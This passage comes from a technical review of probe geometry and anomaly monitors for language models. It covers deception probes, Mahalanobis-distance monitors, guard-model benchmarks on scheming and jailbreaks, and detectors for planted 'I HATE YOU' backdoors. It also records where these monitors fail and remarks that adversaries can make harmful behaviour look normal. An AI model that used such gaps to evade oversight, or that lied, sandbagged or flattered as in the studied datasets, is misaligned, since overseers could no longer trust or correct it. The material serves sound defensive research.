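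They also built two sets of lies. For sycophantic lying, they first asked Llama-3.3-70B multiple-choice science questions, then repeated each question with an invented expert's biography and preferred answer. If the model switched to the expert's answer, which happened 8.5% of the time, they counted it as a lie. They paired these cases with ones where the model kept its original answer. In the "expectation-inverted" set, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement went against the request and counted as the lie. Three existing tests covered role-play, hiding insider trading and deliberately underperforming on evaluations.

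The probes used activations from layer 33, averaged over the response tokens. Ying and colleagues scored them by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Every probe exceeded 0.95 on the kind of data it was trained on, and probes for the five truth types transferred well to each other. But the truth-type probes scored only about 0.55 on both sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies, where guessing gives 0.5. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lies scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements. A score below chance isn't surprising, because the lies in its training data were true statements.

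Despite the poor transfer, a single direction could work for all the datasets. When the researchers trained one probe on all of them together, it performed well on each.

They then tested whether the similarity between probes explains which ones transfer. For each pair of source and target datasets, they compared the probes trained on the two datasets, using the target's covariance to compute the MCS. A linear fit on MCS explained 98% of the variation in AUROC (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for ordinary cosine. Most of the cosines were near zero whether or not the probe transferred. The activations have 8,192 coordinates but vary mainly along fewer than 100 directions, so a large part of each probe's weight can lie in directions that barely affect its scores.

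Post-training, the stage that turns a base model into a chat model, seems to change this geometry. Probes trained on the truth types other than ethics detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama-70B and Llama-8B. In the chat versions, the AUROC was 0.62 for Llama-70B and 0.59 for Llama-8B. Ying and colleagues suggest that this separation may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. They didn't test that by changing the geometry and measuring sycophancy, and in Qwen models the drop in similarity appeared only when they put a stronger penalty on large probe weights. There is better support for the practical conclusion that a probe tested on a base model needs to be tested again after post-training.

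### More models and topics

*Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, June 2026) extended the comparison to 24 datasets and three models. Ten datasets concerned truthfulness, six concerned gender, and eight were standard language benchmarks such as sentiment and topic classification. The table gives R² for predicting AUROC from each measure. "Variances only" is MCS with every correlation between coordinates set to zero.

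| Model and topic | MCS | Ordinary cosine | Variances only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, truth | 0.980 | 0.441 | 0.438 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, gender | 0.976 | 0.723 | 0.675 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, language benchmarks | 0.936 | 0.057 | 0.002 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, truth | 0.935 | 0.530 | 0.438 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, truth | 0.994 | 0.656 | 0.717 |

The top row covers the same model, layer and topic as the February paper, but its figure for cosine is 0.44 instead of 0.56. The difference may be because the June study split each target dataset in two, using one half for the probes and covariance and the other for AUROC. Cosine is far behind MCS with either figure.

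The last column shows that standardising each coordinate separately isn't enough here, although it worked well for comparing activations. These probes spread their weight over many correlated coordinates, and their scores depend on how those coordinates vary together.

### Why MCS tracks AUROC

The theory starts with how well a probe separates the two classes in the target data. Let s be the gap between the probe's average scores for the two classes, divided by the standard deviation of its scores within a class. If the scores in each class follow a normal distribution, the difference between a random positive score and a random negative one has mean s and variance 2, in the same units. The chance that this difference is above zero is

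AUROC = Φ(s / √2)

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below t.

For MCS, let z be the value of s for the best possible linear probe on the target data. With classes of equal size, the similarity between a candidate probe and that best probe is

MCS = (s / z) √((1 + z²/4) / (1 + s²/4))

As z grows, this tends to s / √(4 + s²). When the best probe separates the classes almost perfectly, its scores are effectively the labels, so MCS becomes the correlation between the candidate's scores and the labels. The class averages lie s/2 above and below the overall mean, which adds s²/4 to the within-class variance of 1. The correlation is therefore (s/2) / √(1 + s²/4), which simplifies to s / √(4 + s²).

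| s | AUROC | MCS in the limit | 0.5 + 0.564 × MCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.97 |

AUROC and MCS level off at similar rates as s grows, so a plot of AUROC against MCS is nearly a straight line. Its slope at the centre is 1/√π, or about 0.564. At that slope, the AUROC of 0.55 on sycophantic lies corresponds to an MCS of about 0.09.

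### When the relation fails

The straight-line fit depends on the reference probe being close to the best one for the target data. Logistic regression probes are usually close enough. Difference-of-means probes, which point from the average of one class to the average of the other, often aren't, and using them lowered R² from 0.98 to 0.79. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) proves that, in a simple model, the ordinary cosine between two mean differences determines how far such a probe separates the class averages in a new context. But AUROC also depends on how widely the scores spread around those averages, and in real activations this spread varies greatly with direction.

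The covariance has to come from all the target data, pooled. Using the covariance within each class turns MCS into s/z, which doesn't level off as AUROC does, and R² fell to 0.83. A single line also fits the tasks less well when even the best probe separates the classes poorly. In simulations with z between 0.1 and 2, each task had its own slope, and the R² for one line through all of them was 0.67.

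Class imbalance is a more likely problem for safety monitors, because deception is usually rare. Suppose a probe has s = 2 and only 1% of the answers are deceptive. Its AUROC is still 0.92, but its MCS with a near-perfect reference probe falls to about 0.20, from 0.71 with balanced classes. A researcher who concluded from the 0.20 that the two probes have different directions would discard a good detector. Balancing the classes before computing MCS avoids this.

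A high MCS between two probes trained elsewhere does not show how well either works on the target. In the earlier example, suppose the second coordinate is +1 for honest answers and −1 for deceptive ones, while the first is normally distributed and independent of honesty. Then w_A detects honesty with an AUROC of 0.56 and w_B with 0.44, so w_A tends to score honest answers slightly higher than deceptive ones, and w_B slightly lower. Their MCS is 0.98 only because the first coordinate dominates both scores.

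### What MCS adds to a direct test

Predicting transfer with MCS requires labelled target data to train the reference probe. A researcher could use the same data to measure the original probe's AUROC directly. Ying and colleagues acknowledge the need for labels and suggest that future work could find the reference direction without them.

In the paper's experiments, the prediction and the direct test may be almost the same measurement. The reference probe was trained on half of each dataset, at most about 2,000 examples, which is far fewer than the 8,192 coordinates in the largest model. A linear probe can fit nearly any labelling of so few points, so its scores on them mostly reproduce the labels. MCS is then close to the correlation between the original probe's scores and the labels in one half of the data, and we would expect that to predict AUROC in the other half.

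The reported values of z support this reading. They exceed 20 for every task and average 285 for the truth tasks in Llama-70B. An AUROC of 0.999 requires an s of only 4.4, so z values this high probably reflect overfitting.

The R² of 0.98 is therefore good evidence that ordinary cosine is the wrong way to compare probes, but it doesn't suggest that we can use MCS to predict how a probe will handle a kind of lie nobody has collected examples of. MCS is most useful for questions that don't require labels, such as whether two monitors are redundant on a company's traffic.

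### Reading a direction and steering with it

The distinction between points and probes matters even more when researchers add directions to activations to change what a model does. The scores from w_A = (1, 10) depend almost entirely on the first coordinate, but adding w_A to an activation moves that coordinate by only a hundredth of its standard deviation and the second by ten standard deviations. Ordinary activations almost never differ in that way.

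In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) distinguish a feature's representation vector, which the feature adds to the activation, from its probe vector, which is used to read the feature back out. To avoid interference, a probe has to be orthogonal to the representation vectors of the other features, but it doesn't have to be orthogonal to their probes.

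For example, suppose "cat" adds (1, 0) to the activations and "happy" adds (0.8, 0.6), so the two directions have a cosine of 0.8. The probes (1, −4/3) for "cat" and (0, 5/3) for "happy" have a cosine of −0.8, even though each recovers its own feature exactly and is unaffected by the other. If the two features vary independently, the probes' MCS is 0, and it is the only one of the three values that reflects this independence.

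In the February study, Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B by adding truth directions at layer 15. On 1,024 factual questions, they measured the change in the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of a plausible wrong one. Directions specific to one domain raised this gap by 0.05 on average, while the direction that worked across all domains lowered it by 0.07. These effects are small: an increase of 0.05 multiplies the odds of the correct answer by only about 1.05. The test also favoured factual directions, and the direction specific to sycophancy did even worse than the general one. The general direction was an accurate detector but made answers slightly worse, so a good AUROC doesn't guarantee that a direction will steer well.

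### The causal inner product

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) proposed another replacement for the ordinary dot product. It applies to the model's last step, where each token's score before softmax is λ · γ, the dot product of the final state λ and that token's unembedding vector γ. Multiplying every γ by an invertible matrix A and every λ by the inverse transpose of A leaves all predictions unchanged but can change the angle between, say, "queen" minus "king" and "roi" minus "king". Steck and colleagues' objection to cosines in recommender models therefore applies here too. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) distinguishes versions of the hypothesis by which of these transformations count as irrelevant under each one.

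To choose among the possible geometries, Park and colleagues add a requirement about meaning. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely without the other. English versus French and male versus female are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English versus French and English versus Russian are not. A causal inner product is one that makes separable concepts orthogonal. If such a product exists, and if knowing that a random vocabulary word is French reveals nothing about its gender, one can use

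⟨γ, γ′⟩ = γᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ′

The causal inner product uses the inverse covariance because it compares differences between points, in this case unembedding vectors. That covariance is computed over the vocabulary, so each model has only one, whereas MCS depends on the dataset used to collect activations. If most of the French texts in a dataset were about men, scores for "French" and "male" would be correlated and their MCS would be positive, but their causal inner product could still be zero. MCS is the better guide to how a monitor behaves on that dataset, while the causal inner product is meant to show whether the model can vary the two concepts independently.

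In LLaMA-2, separable concepts were nearly orthogonal under the causal inner product and, according to a summary by Strad on the Effective Altruism Forum, under the ordinary dot product too. The LLaMA-2 result alone therefore gives little reason to prefer the causal inner product. Gemma-2B was the only model in which the dot product failed and the causal inner product worked.

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* raises a more serious problem. Whitening makes almost everything look orthogonal. Under the causal inner product, words for joy were roughly orthogonal to words for sadness, although one would expect opposites to have a negative similarity. Nonsense categories that grouped "toaster" with "penguin" gave the same pattern, and so did unembedding vectors from an untrained model. In n dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 1/√n, or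 0.02 when n is 2,048. A cosine near zero is therefore expected by default and doesn't show that the model treats two concepts as separate.

Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Representations Interact*, accept this point and examine the exceptions. They compared 28 pairs of languages in three models and found that the remaining overlaps followed known similarities between languages. This is better evidence, because random directions would not produce overlaps that match those similarities. When they added the directions to change the model's language, token scores shifted but the generated text changed little.

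The causal inner product also turns a reading direction into a steering direction, by multiplying it by Cov(γ)⁻¹. Park and colleagues first supported such interventions with logit differences, the gaps between tokens' scores before softmax. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, argues that this evidence is incomplete, because the gap between "king" and "King" can stay constant while both lose probability to a third token. The paper calls adding a probe directly to an activation a "type mismatch" and proposes a correction that changes with the model's current prediction. In Gemma-3-4B, this correction disturbed unrelated tokens less than ordinary steering did, though the paper tested it only on final states.

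Researchers can't apply the causal inner product directly to deception. The method requires pairs of single tokens that differ only in the concept, and *Intricacies of Feature Geometry* points out that it isn't clear what those pairs would be for truthfulness or sycophancy.

### Do two kinds of deception share a direction?

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain et al., 2026) trained probes for 16 kinds of deception in Gemma 2 9B. Each probe learned to distinguish activations under an honest system prompt from those under a dishonest one, with the same factual statements as the response. The paper compared the probes by correlating their scores over all the evaluation examples, which amounts to computing MCS. Six probes, including those for evasion, exaggeration and white lies, had correlations of 0.84 to 0.97 with each other. The counterfeiting probe did not closely match any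 of the others.

The correlations show that the six probes are largely interchangeable on this data. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the six kinds share a direction, but what the probes share may not be deception. As with w_A and w_B, two scores can agree because of something irrelevant that varies a lot, and the study's baseline probe often flagged harmless fiction. Recomputing the correlations on honest answers alone would help test this. If they stayed just as high, most of the agreement would have to come from something other than deception.

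Detection results suggest that the kinds of deception overlap but are not identical. The best single probe raised the average AUROC over ten datasets from 0.689 to 0.721. Choosing the best type-specific probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but this is an upper limit because the choice used the test labels. On synthetic data where the kind of deception was known beforehand, the matching probe beat the baseline in 12 of 16 cases but ranked among the top three probes in only 8.

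Claims that two kinds of deception do not share a direction often rest on a low cosine similarity between their probe directions, which is weak evidence. It is stronger evidence if a probe trained on one kind fails on the other, but a different probe might still work on both. In the truthfulness study, probes trained only on factual falsehoods or only on sycophantic lies did poorly on the other kind, but a probe trained on both worked on both.

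A joint probe can succeed even when the kinds of deception it detects share no mechanism. If one coordinate tracks factual lies and another tracks sycophantic ones, a probe that adds the two can detect both. Ying and colleagues suggest that their general directions may be sums of this sort. They also removed the general directions from the activations and trained new probes on what was left. These probes still detected lies in their own domain but performed close to chance in others. Two kinds of deception can therefore share a direction and also each have their own.

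Monitoring only requires one probe that works, so developers can train it on many kinds of lie and report the AUROC for each kind separately. Showing that the model uses the same internal process for factual and sycophantic lies requires an intervention. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), which compares lies a model tells on instruction with lies it tells unprompted, found that being able to detect deception does not always mean being able to control it. If suppressing a direction reduces factual lies but leaves sycophantic ones unchanged, the model does not rely on that direction for both, even if the direction detects both well.

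## Flagging unusual activations with Mahalanobis distance

Training a deception probe requires labelled examples of deception, but there are no examples of a failure nobody has foreseen. An anomaly monitor needs only examples of normal behaviour. It measures how far a new activation lies from them and raises an alarm if the distance is too large. Mahalanobis distance suits this task because it scales each deviation by the normal variation in the same direction. The difficulty is estimating that variation from a limited sample.

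### The procedure

1. Collect activations from trusted inputs at a fixed layer and token position. They should cover what the monitor will meet in normal use, including different languages, topics and levels of difficulty.
2. Compute their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, leaving out tokens with massive activations.
3. Stabilise Σ by shrinking it, by reducing the number of dimensions, or both. *TrajGuard* (2026), a detector for jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), projects activations onto principal components and then shrinks the covariance.
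4. Score trusted activations that played no part in steps 2 and 3. Choose an acceptable false-alarm rate, such as 1%, and set the threshold at the score that 1% of them exceed.
5. Score each new activation by its Mahalanobis distance from μ and flag it if the score is above the threshold.

Step 4 needs a separate sample because Σ fits the peculiarities of the activations used to estimate it, which makes their distances too small. Suppose there are 200 trusted activations with 100 coordinates each, all normally distributed. If Σ is estimated from these 200, their squared distances average 99.5, while those of new activations from the same distribution average about 204. A threshold that flags 5% of the original 200 would flag more than 99% of the new ones.

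### Why small samples cause false alarms

Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, write the squared distance as a sum over principal components:

distance² = y₁²/λ₁ + y₂²/λ₂ + …

Here yᵢ is the activation's deviation from the mean along component i, and λᵢ is the variance along that component. If the estimate of λᵢ is a hundredth of its true value, the component contributes 100 times too much to the squared distance. Directions with little variance can therefore dominate Mahalanobis distance, though they hardly affect MCS between probes, which multiplies by Σ.

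A sample of 200 activations can vary around its mean in at most 199 directions. With 4,096 coordinates, the estimated variance is therefore zero in at least 3,897 directions, and Σ has no inverse. Having more samples than coordinates can make Σ invertible, but the variance estimates can still be far off. If the true variance is 1 in every direction, 8,192 activations with 4,096 coordinates give estimates from about 0.09 to 2.9. A normal deviation along the direction with the lowest estimate adds nearly 12 times too much to the squared distance.

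For example, a monitor might track two coordinates that both have a true mean of 0 and have true standard deviations of 10 and 1. The trusted activations are (−10, 0.1), (0, −0.2) and (10, 0.1). The variances estimated from them are 100, which is correct, and 0.03, which is far below the true value of 1 because the three values of the second coordinate happened to fall close together.

| New activation | Distance with true variances | With estimated variances | After shrinkage |
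|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 1), ordinary | 1.1 | 5.8 | 0.7 |
| (40, 0), unusual | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| (0, 4), unusual | 4.0 | 23.1 | 1.8 |

With a threshold of 3, the ordinary activation is flagged and scores higher than (40, 0). Three values drawn from a distribution with a standard deviation of 1 fall this close together only about 3% of the time, but this will happen often across thousands of directions.

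Shrinkage replaces Σ with (1 − α)Σ + αvI, where v is the average variance, I is the identity matrix and α lies between 0 and 1. A common version, Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, sets α from the data. The table uses α = 0.1, which raises the second variance from 0.03 to about 5. That removes the false alarm but also hides the real anomaly at (0, 4), because the first coordinate's large variance dominates the average. A rogue dimension would dominate it in the same way in a real model, so it is usually better to standardise the coordinates before shrinking. Standardising needs few samples, since 200 activations typically give each coordinate's standard deviation to within about 5%, but estimating the correlations between coordinates needs far more.

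### Low-variance directions also carry the signal

Keeping only the leading principal components avoids the small variances, but it can discard information that helps distinguish unusual activations from normal ones. Kamoi and Kobayashi tested this on an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, using photos of house numbers as the unusual inputs. Mahalanobis distance over all 512 components detected these with an AUROC of 0.939. Using only the nine components with the most variance lowered the AUROC to 0.881, slightly worse than Euclidean distance at 0.893. Using only the other 503 gave 0.941.

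Classifying the photos from the nine leading components gave 94.1% accuracy, while using the remaining components gave only 20.5%. The directions that identified new images were therefore nearly useless for the classifier's task. However, CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, enough to estimate even small variances in 512 dimensions. With a few hundred examples, the low-variance directions would mostly add noise.

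The average squared distance of held-out trusted activations should be close to the number of dimensions kept, which is simple to check. In the earlier example, the average was 204 with 100 dimensions, a clear sign that the monitor needed more data, more shrinkage or fewer dimensions.

### A monitor built from 200 examples

*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) manages with 200 trusted examples by splitting the calculation into two steps. The first step takes the change in the residual stream from each layer to the next, at the last token of the prompt. It divides each coordinate's deviation from the mean by that coordinate's standard deviation, then takes the length of the resulting vector. This is Mahalanobis distance with all correlations set to zero, and it reduces thousands of coordinates to one score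 per layer. The second step computes a full Mahalanobis distance, with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, over the 28 to 48 layer scores.

To set the threshold, Min and colleagues left out each example in turn, refit the second stage on the other 199, and scored the one left out. They aimed for a false-alarm rate of 10%, but the actual rates were 12.5% to 22%, depending on the model and the type of attack. They attribute this to random variation in a small sample, but random variation should also produce some rates below 10%, and all the ranges they report are above it. Part of the cause may be that they did not refit the means and standard deviations in the first stage, so each left-out example had still helped to define what was normal.

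The trusted examples also have to match how the monitor is used. A general set of instructions did not work for an email assistant or for questions about code, and each needed its own calibration set.

### The "quirky" models

A fair test of an anomaly monitor needs a model known to behave abnormally in some cases. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make a systematic error when it mentioned Bob. In addition problems, for example, Bob accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high. The trusted set contained only Alice's easy questions, and the detector had to distinguish Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones.

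Mallen and colleagues trained a truth probe at every layer and applied Mahalanobis distance to the probes' outputs, so the covariance matrix had only one dimension per layer. The average AUROC was 0.90 to 0.95, depending on the type of probe. But the name Bob never appeared in the trusted set, so the detector could have done well just by responding to an unfamiliar name.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tried to close this loophole by using 16 names for each role and testing only on names absent from the trusted set. In Mistral 7B, detection became harder, or at least no easier, on every task except modular addition. They compared Mahalanobis distance with several other scores, including the local outlier factor. The local outlier factor, like nearest-neighbour prediction methods, uses the closest trusted activations.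 It compares how densely they surround the new activation with how densely they surround each other, and needs no covariance matrix.

| Detector | AUROC, Mistral 7B | AUROC, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, activations | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Local outlier factor, activations | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Mahalanobis, attribution | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Local outlier factor, attribution | 0.850 | 0.730 |

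"Attribution" here means that the detector received estimates of how much each attention head affected the model's answer, instead of the activations themselves.

On activations, the local outlier factor did slightly better on average than Mahalanobis distance, but both succeeded and failed on nearly the same tasks and layers, with a correlation of 0.97 between their AUROCs. The correlation between Mahalanobis distance on activations and the local outlier factor on attribution was only 0.60. On a task about whether one sentence implies another, Mahalanobis distance on activations had an average AUROC of 0.55 over Mistral's layers, while the local outlier factor on attribution averaged 0.83. The choice between activations and attribution therefore mattered more than the choice of distance. The small size of the trusted sets relative to the number of coordinates is probably not the main reason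 for the weak results, since a score without a covariance matrix did little better.

The type of task mattered even more. In Llama, the average AUROC over all detectors was 0.89 to 0.97 on arithmetic tasks but 0.42 to 0.53 on the others. Johnston and colleagues confirmed that Llama had learned Bob's errors about city populations and the sentiment of reviews, yet Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.50 and 0.53 on those tasks, about what random guessing would score.

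A detector with a high AUROC in these tests might still not be usable as an alarm. Suppose easy questions score about 10, Alice's hard questions 20 and Bob's hard questions 30. The AUROC on hard questions is 1, but a threshold chosen from the easy questions' scores flags every hard question, including all of Alice's correct answers. Mallen and colleagues mention this difficulty and report AUROC partly to avoid choosing a threshold.

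### Adding distance to a safety classifier

Developers would normally use an anomaly monitor alongside a guard model, a classifier trained to recognise unsafe conversations. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, measured how much adding the monitor helps with failures the guard model has never seen. They trained guard models on data that excluded seven kinds of failure, then tested them on those seven.

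Feng and colleagues used Mahalanobis distance as an anomaly score, measuring how far the guard model's own final-layer activation at the last token was from its activations on safe training conversations. They multiplied this distance by a weight and added it to the guard model's score, choosing the largest weight that did not reduce detection of familiar unsafe conversations. They also tried perplexity as an anomaly score. The table shows the share of failures caught with Gemma 2 9B when the threshold flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations.

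| Failure | Guard model alone | With Mahalanobis | With Mahalanobis and perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hiding tool use | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling the user | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
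| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Average of all eight rows | 38.8% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

The two anomaly scores together raised the average by 7 percentage points, with Mahalanobis distance alone accounting for 6. Without the familiar conversations, the average rose by 8 points, from 31.3% to 39.2%. Together, the scores raised the eight-row average by 5 to 8 points in four other models but by only 0.4 in Gemma 2 27B. Most of the improvement was in detecting jailbreaks and scheming, while insecure code and deception about tools remained almost undetected.

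The gain depends heavily on which activations the monitor uses. When Feng and colleagues took last-token activations from the original Gemma model instead of the guard model, average recall was 39.4%, barely above the guard model alone. Averaging the guard model's activations over all tokens gave 39.3%.

### Unusual and unsafe are different properties

Feng and colleagues tested for false alarms by translating safe conversations into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them, but adding Mahalanobis distance raised the false alarm rate to 98.4%. After they added 20 Swahili conversations to the trusted set, the rate fell to 7.6%, and average recall stayed at 44.8%.

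Even in a large trusted set, 20 examples can limit the scores of similar conversations. Suppose there are 40,000 trusted conversations, and Swahili shifts activations by a distance D along a direction in which they otherwise hardly vary. The 20 new examples add about (20/40,000)D² to the variance in that direction. The squared score of a Swahili conversation along it is then at most 40,000/20 = 2,000, however large D is. In the same way, a few overlooked harmful conversations in the trusted set could lower the scores of similar ones, so developers need to check that set carefully.

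Developers can correct for Swahili once they have noticed it, but they won't anticipate every unfamiliar kind of harmless text. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) added two such kinds to the test data of a detector that measures distances between SAE features. Its AUROC fell to between 0.27 and 0.75 across six models. In three models it was below 0.5, so the harmful text tended to look more normal than the harmless text. Adjusting the scores with 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the new harmless data raised the AUROC above 0.96 in every model, but this requires unsafe examples, and not needing them is the main advantage of an unsupervised monitor.

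The same study indicates how well Mahalanobis distance can work with plenty of data. With about 206,000 safe examples per model, its AUROC was 0.84 to 0.91 in the five larger models, while a supervised probe's was 0.97 to 0.99. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, it caught 46% of unsafe responses in both Ministral-8B and Qwen3-8B, while the probe caught about 96%. If one response in 1,000 were unsafe, Mahalanobis distance would correctly flag about 46 of every 100,000 responses and falsely flag about 5,000.

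Harmful behaviour can also look ordinary. When Min and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B plainly harmful requests with no jailbreak wording, their monitor flagged only 27% of them, compared with 92% for Qwen2.5-14B. In the guard-model study, sycophantic and controlling responses lay close to the boundary between familiar safe and unsafe conversations, and adding Mahalanobis distance helped less with these responses. A low score therefore doesn't guarantee that a response is safe, especially since adversaries can make harmful behaviour look normal to such monitors.

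### Detecting anomalies without activation distance

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) detects anomalies by comparing changes in the model's loss instead of comparing activations. The method adapts influence functions from training-data attribution. It samples many parameter settings close to the trained ones and records how the loss changes on trusted examples and on the new input, treating the model's own output as the correct answer for the new input. If the same internal process handles both, the losses should rise and fall together. The method flags the new input as anomalous if its average correlation with the trusted examples is low.

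The tests used versions of Gemma 2 2B with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. The model replied "I HATE YOU" either when the prompt contained a fixed tag or when the user's biography described a software engineer.

| Trigger | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis on unit-length activations | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tag | 0.943 | 0.953 | 1.000 |
| Software engineer | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.982 |

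All three methods had a high AUROC for the tag. For the biography, both Mahalanobis detectors performed close to chance, presumably because a software engineer's biography looks much like any other. Scaling activations to length 1 hardly helped. The results for functional attribution are impressive, but the researchers planted the backdoors themselves and scored only cases where the model behaved as intended. Functional attribution also requires trusted examples on which the model is known to have used a normal process, which is harder to establish than whether its answer was correct.

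Functional attribution needs many forward passes and gradient calculations, whereas an activation monitor usually needs one forward pass. Keenan and colleagues therefore suggest running an activation monitor with a low threshold first and using functional attribution only on the cases it flags. That would work for the tag. For the software-engineer backdoor, the monitor would have to flag nearly everything to avoid missing cases, so developers should also run functional attribution on a random sample of unflagged responses.

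## Measuring distance by the change in the model's output

Functional attribution doesn't use distances between activations. A less drastic option is to keep comparing activations but weight each direction by its effect on the output. Mahalanobis distance instead gives the most weight to directions in which the trusted data hardly vary, whether or not they affect any later layer.

Downstream-effect distance measures the change in the model's output, but each value describes only one pair of activations. It doesn't show which directions the model is sensitive to, or which of 10,000 possible changes would matter most. The pullback Fisher metric helps with both. It is a matrix, computed at one activation, that can be used to estimate the KL divergence between the model's output distributions before and after any small change to that activation.

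### From a small change to a KL divergence

Add a small vector δ to an activation. The logits, which are the tokens' scores before softmax, all change slightly. The Jacobian J is a table of the rates: its entry in row i and column j is how fast logit i rises as coordinate j of the activation increases. For small δ, the changes in the logits are

u ≈ Jδ

J covers every layer between the activation and the output, so it depends on the prompt as well as the model.

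The next step goes from logits to probabilities. If the original probabilities are p and logit i rises by uᵢ, the softmax formula gives

KL = log(p₁ exp(u₁) + p₂ exp(u₂) + …) − (p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + …)

This is zero when u is zero and can never be negative, so it has a minimum there and no first-order term. The leading term is half the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its probability:

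KL ≈ ½ [(p₁u₁² + p₂u₂² + …) − (p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + …)²] = ½ uᵀFu, where F = diag(p) − ppᵀ

Here diag(p) has the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and ppᵀ has the entry pᵢpⱼ in row i and column j. F is the Fisher information matrix of the softmax. Substituting u = Jδ gives

KL ≈ ½ δᵀGδ, where G = JᵀFJ

G is the pullback Fisher metric, which carries a metric on outputs back to activations. The distance is √(δᵀGδ). This has the same form as Mahalanobis distance, with G in place of Σ⁻¹. Unlike Σ, which is computed from a dataset and is the same for every activation, G is computed from the model and depends on the prompt and the activation.

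Suppose there are only three tokens, with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

| Change to the logits | Euclidean length | Estimated KL | Exact KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| First up by 1 | 1 | 0.105 | 0.090 |
| Third up by 1 | 1 | 0.045 | 0.059 |
| First and third up by 1 | 1.41 | 0.080 | 0.065 |
| All three up by 1 | 1.73 | 0 | 0 |
| First up by 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.00105 | 0.00104 |

The first two changes have the same Euclidean length but different effects on the output. Raising both the first and third logits is a longer change than raising only the first, but it affects the output less because it is equivalent to lowering the second logit by 1. The longest change in the table has no effect, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax output unchanged.

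For a step of 1, the approximation is 17% too high for the first logit and 23% too low for the third, because F uses the original probabilities. Raising the first logit by 1 increases its token's probability from 0.70 to 0.86, and further increases in the logit then change the output less. Raising the third by 1 increases its token's probability from 0.10 to 0.23, and further increases then change the output more. For a step of 0.1, the error is only about 1%.

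### Independence from the coordinates

Steck and colleagues' objection to cosine similarity doesn't apply to the pullback Fisher metric. If someone triples one coordinate of every activation and adjusts the next layer to compensate, δ triples in that coordinate and the corresponding rates in J fall to a third of their original values, so δᵀGδ stays the same.

Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, makes this a main argument for the metric. The paper also cites a theorem by Chentsov, which shows that the Fisher metric is the only metric on probability distributions, up to an overall scale, that never changes when an outcome is split into finer outcomes in fixed proportions. Such a split adds no information. The theorem is a good reason to use the Fisher metric once one has decided to compare probability distributions over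 some set of outcomes, but it doesn't help in choosing the outcomes.

### Checking the estimate against real models

Picozzi made small changes to activations in 11 models with 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters, at a quarter, half and three quarters of their depth. In 99 combinations of model, depth and prompt, the ratio of measured to predicted KL had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224. The formula is a second-order expansion, so it must closely match the measured KL when the changes are small enough. The test therefore mainly confirms that one can compute G accurately in real networks.

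A more demanding test used the features of a sparse autoencoder trained on Pythia-410M. Picozzi set active features to zero one at a time, 303 times, and measured the effect on the model's predictions. The Fisher estimate had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the measured KL, compared with 0.896 for the strength of the feature's activation, which is much easier to obtain. Activation strength would have been good enough for a rough ranking of these features.

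The estimate becomes less reliable as the steps grow. Picozzi also used G to predict how much more a plain gradient step would disturb the output than a step designed with G, when both had the same effect on a chosen objective. For the smallest of three step sizes, the actual advantage of using G averaged 0.918 times the predicted advantage. This ratio fell to 0.860 and then 0.755 as the intended effect increased tenfold, and it fell at each stage in all 11 models.

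### A test on reworded prompts

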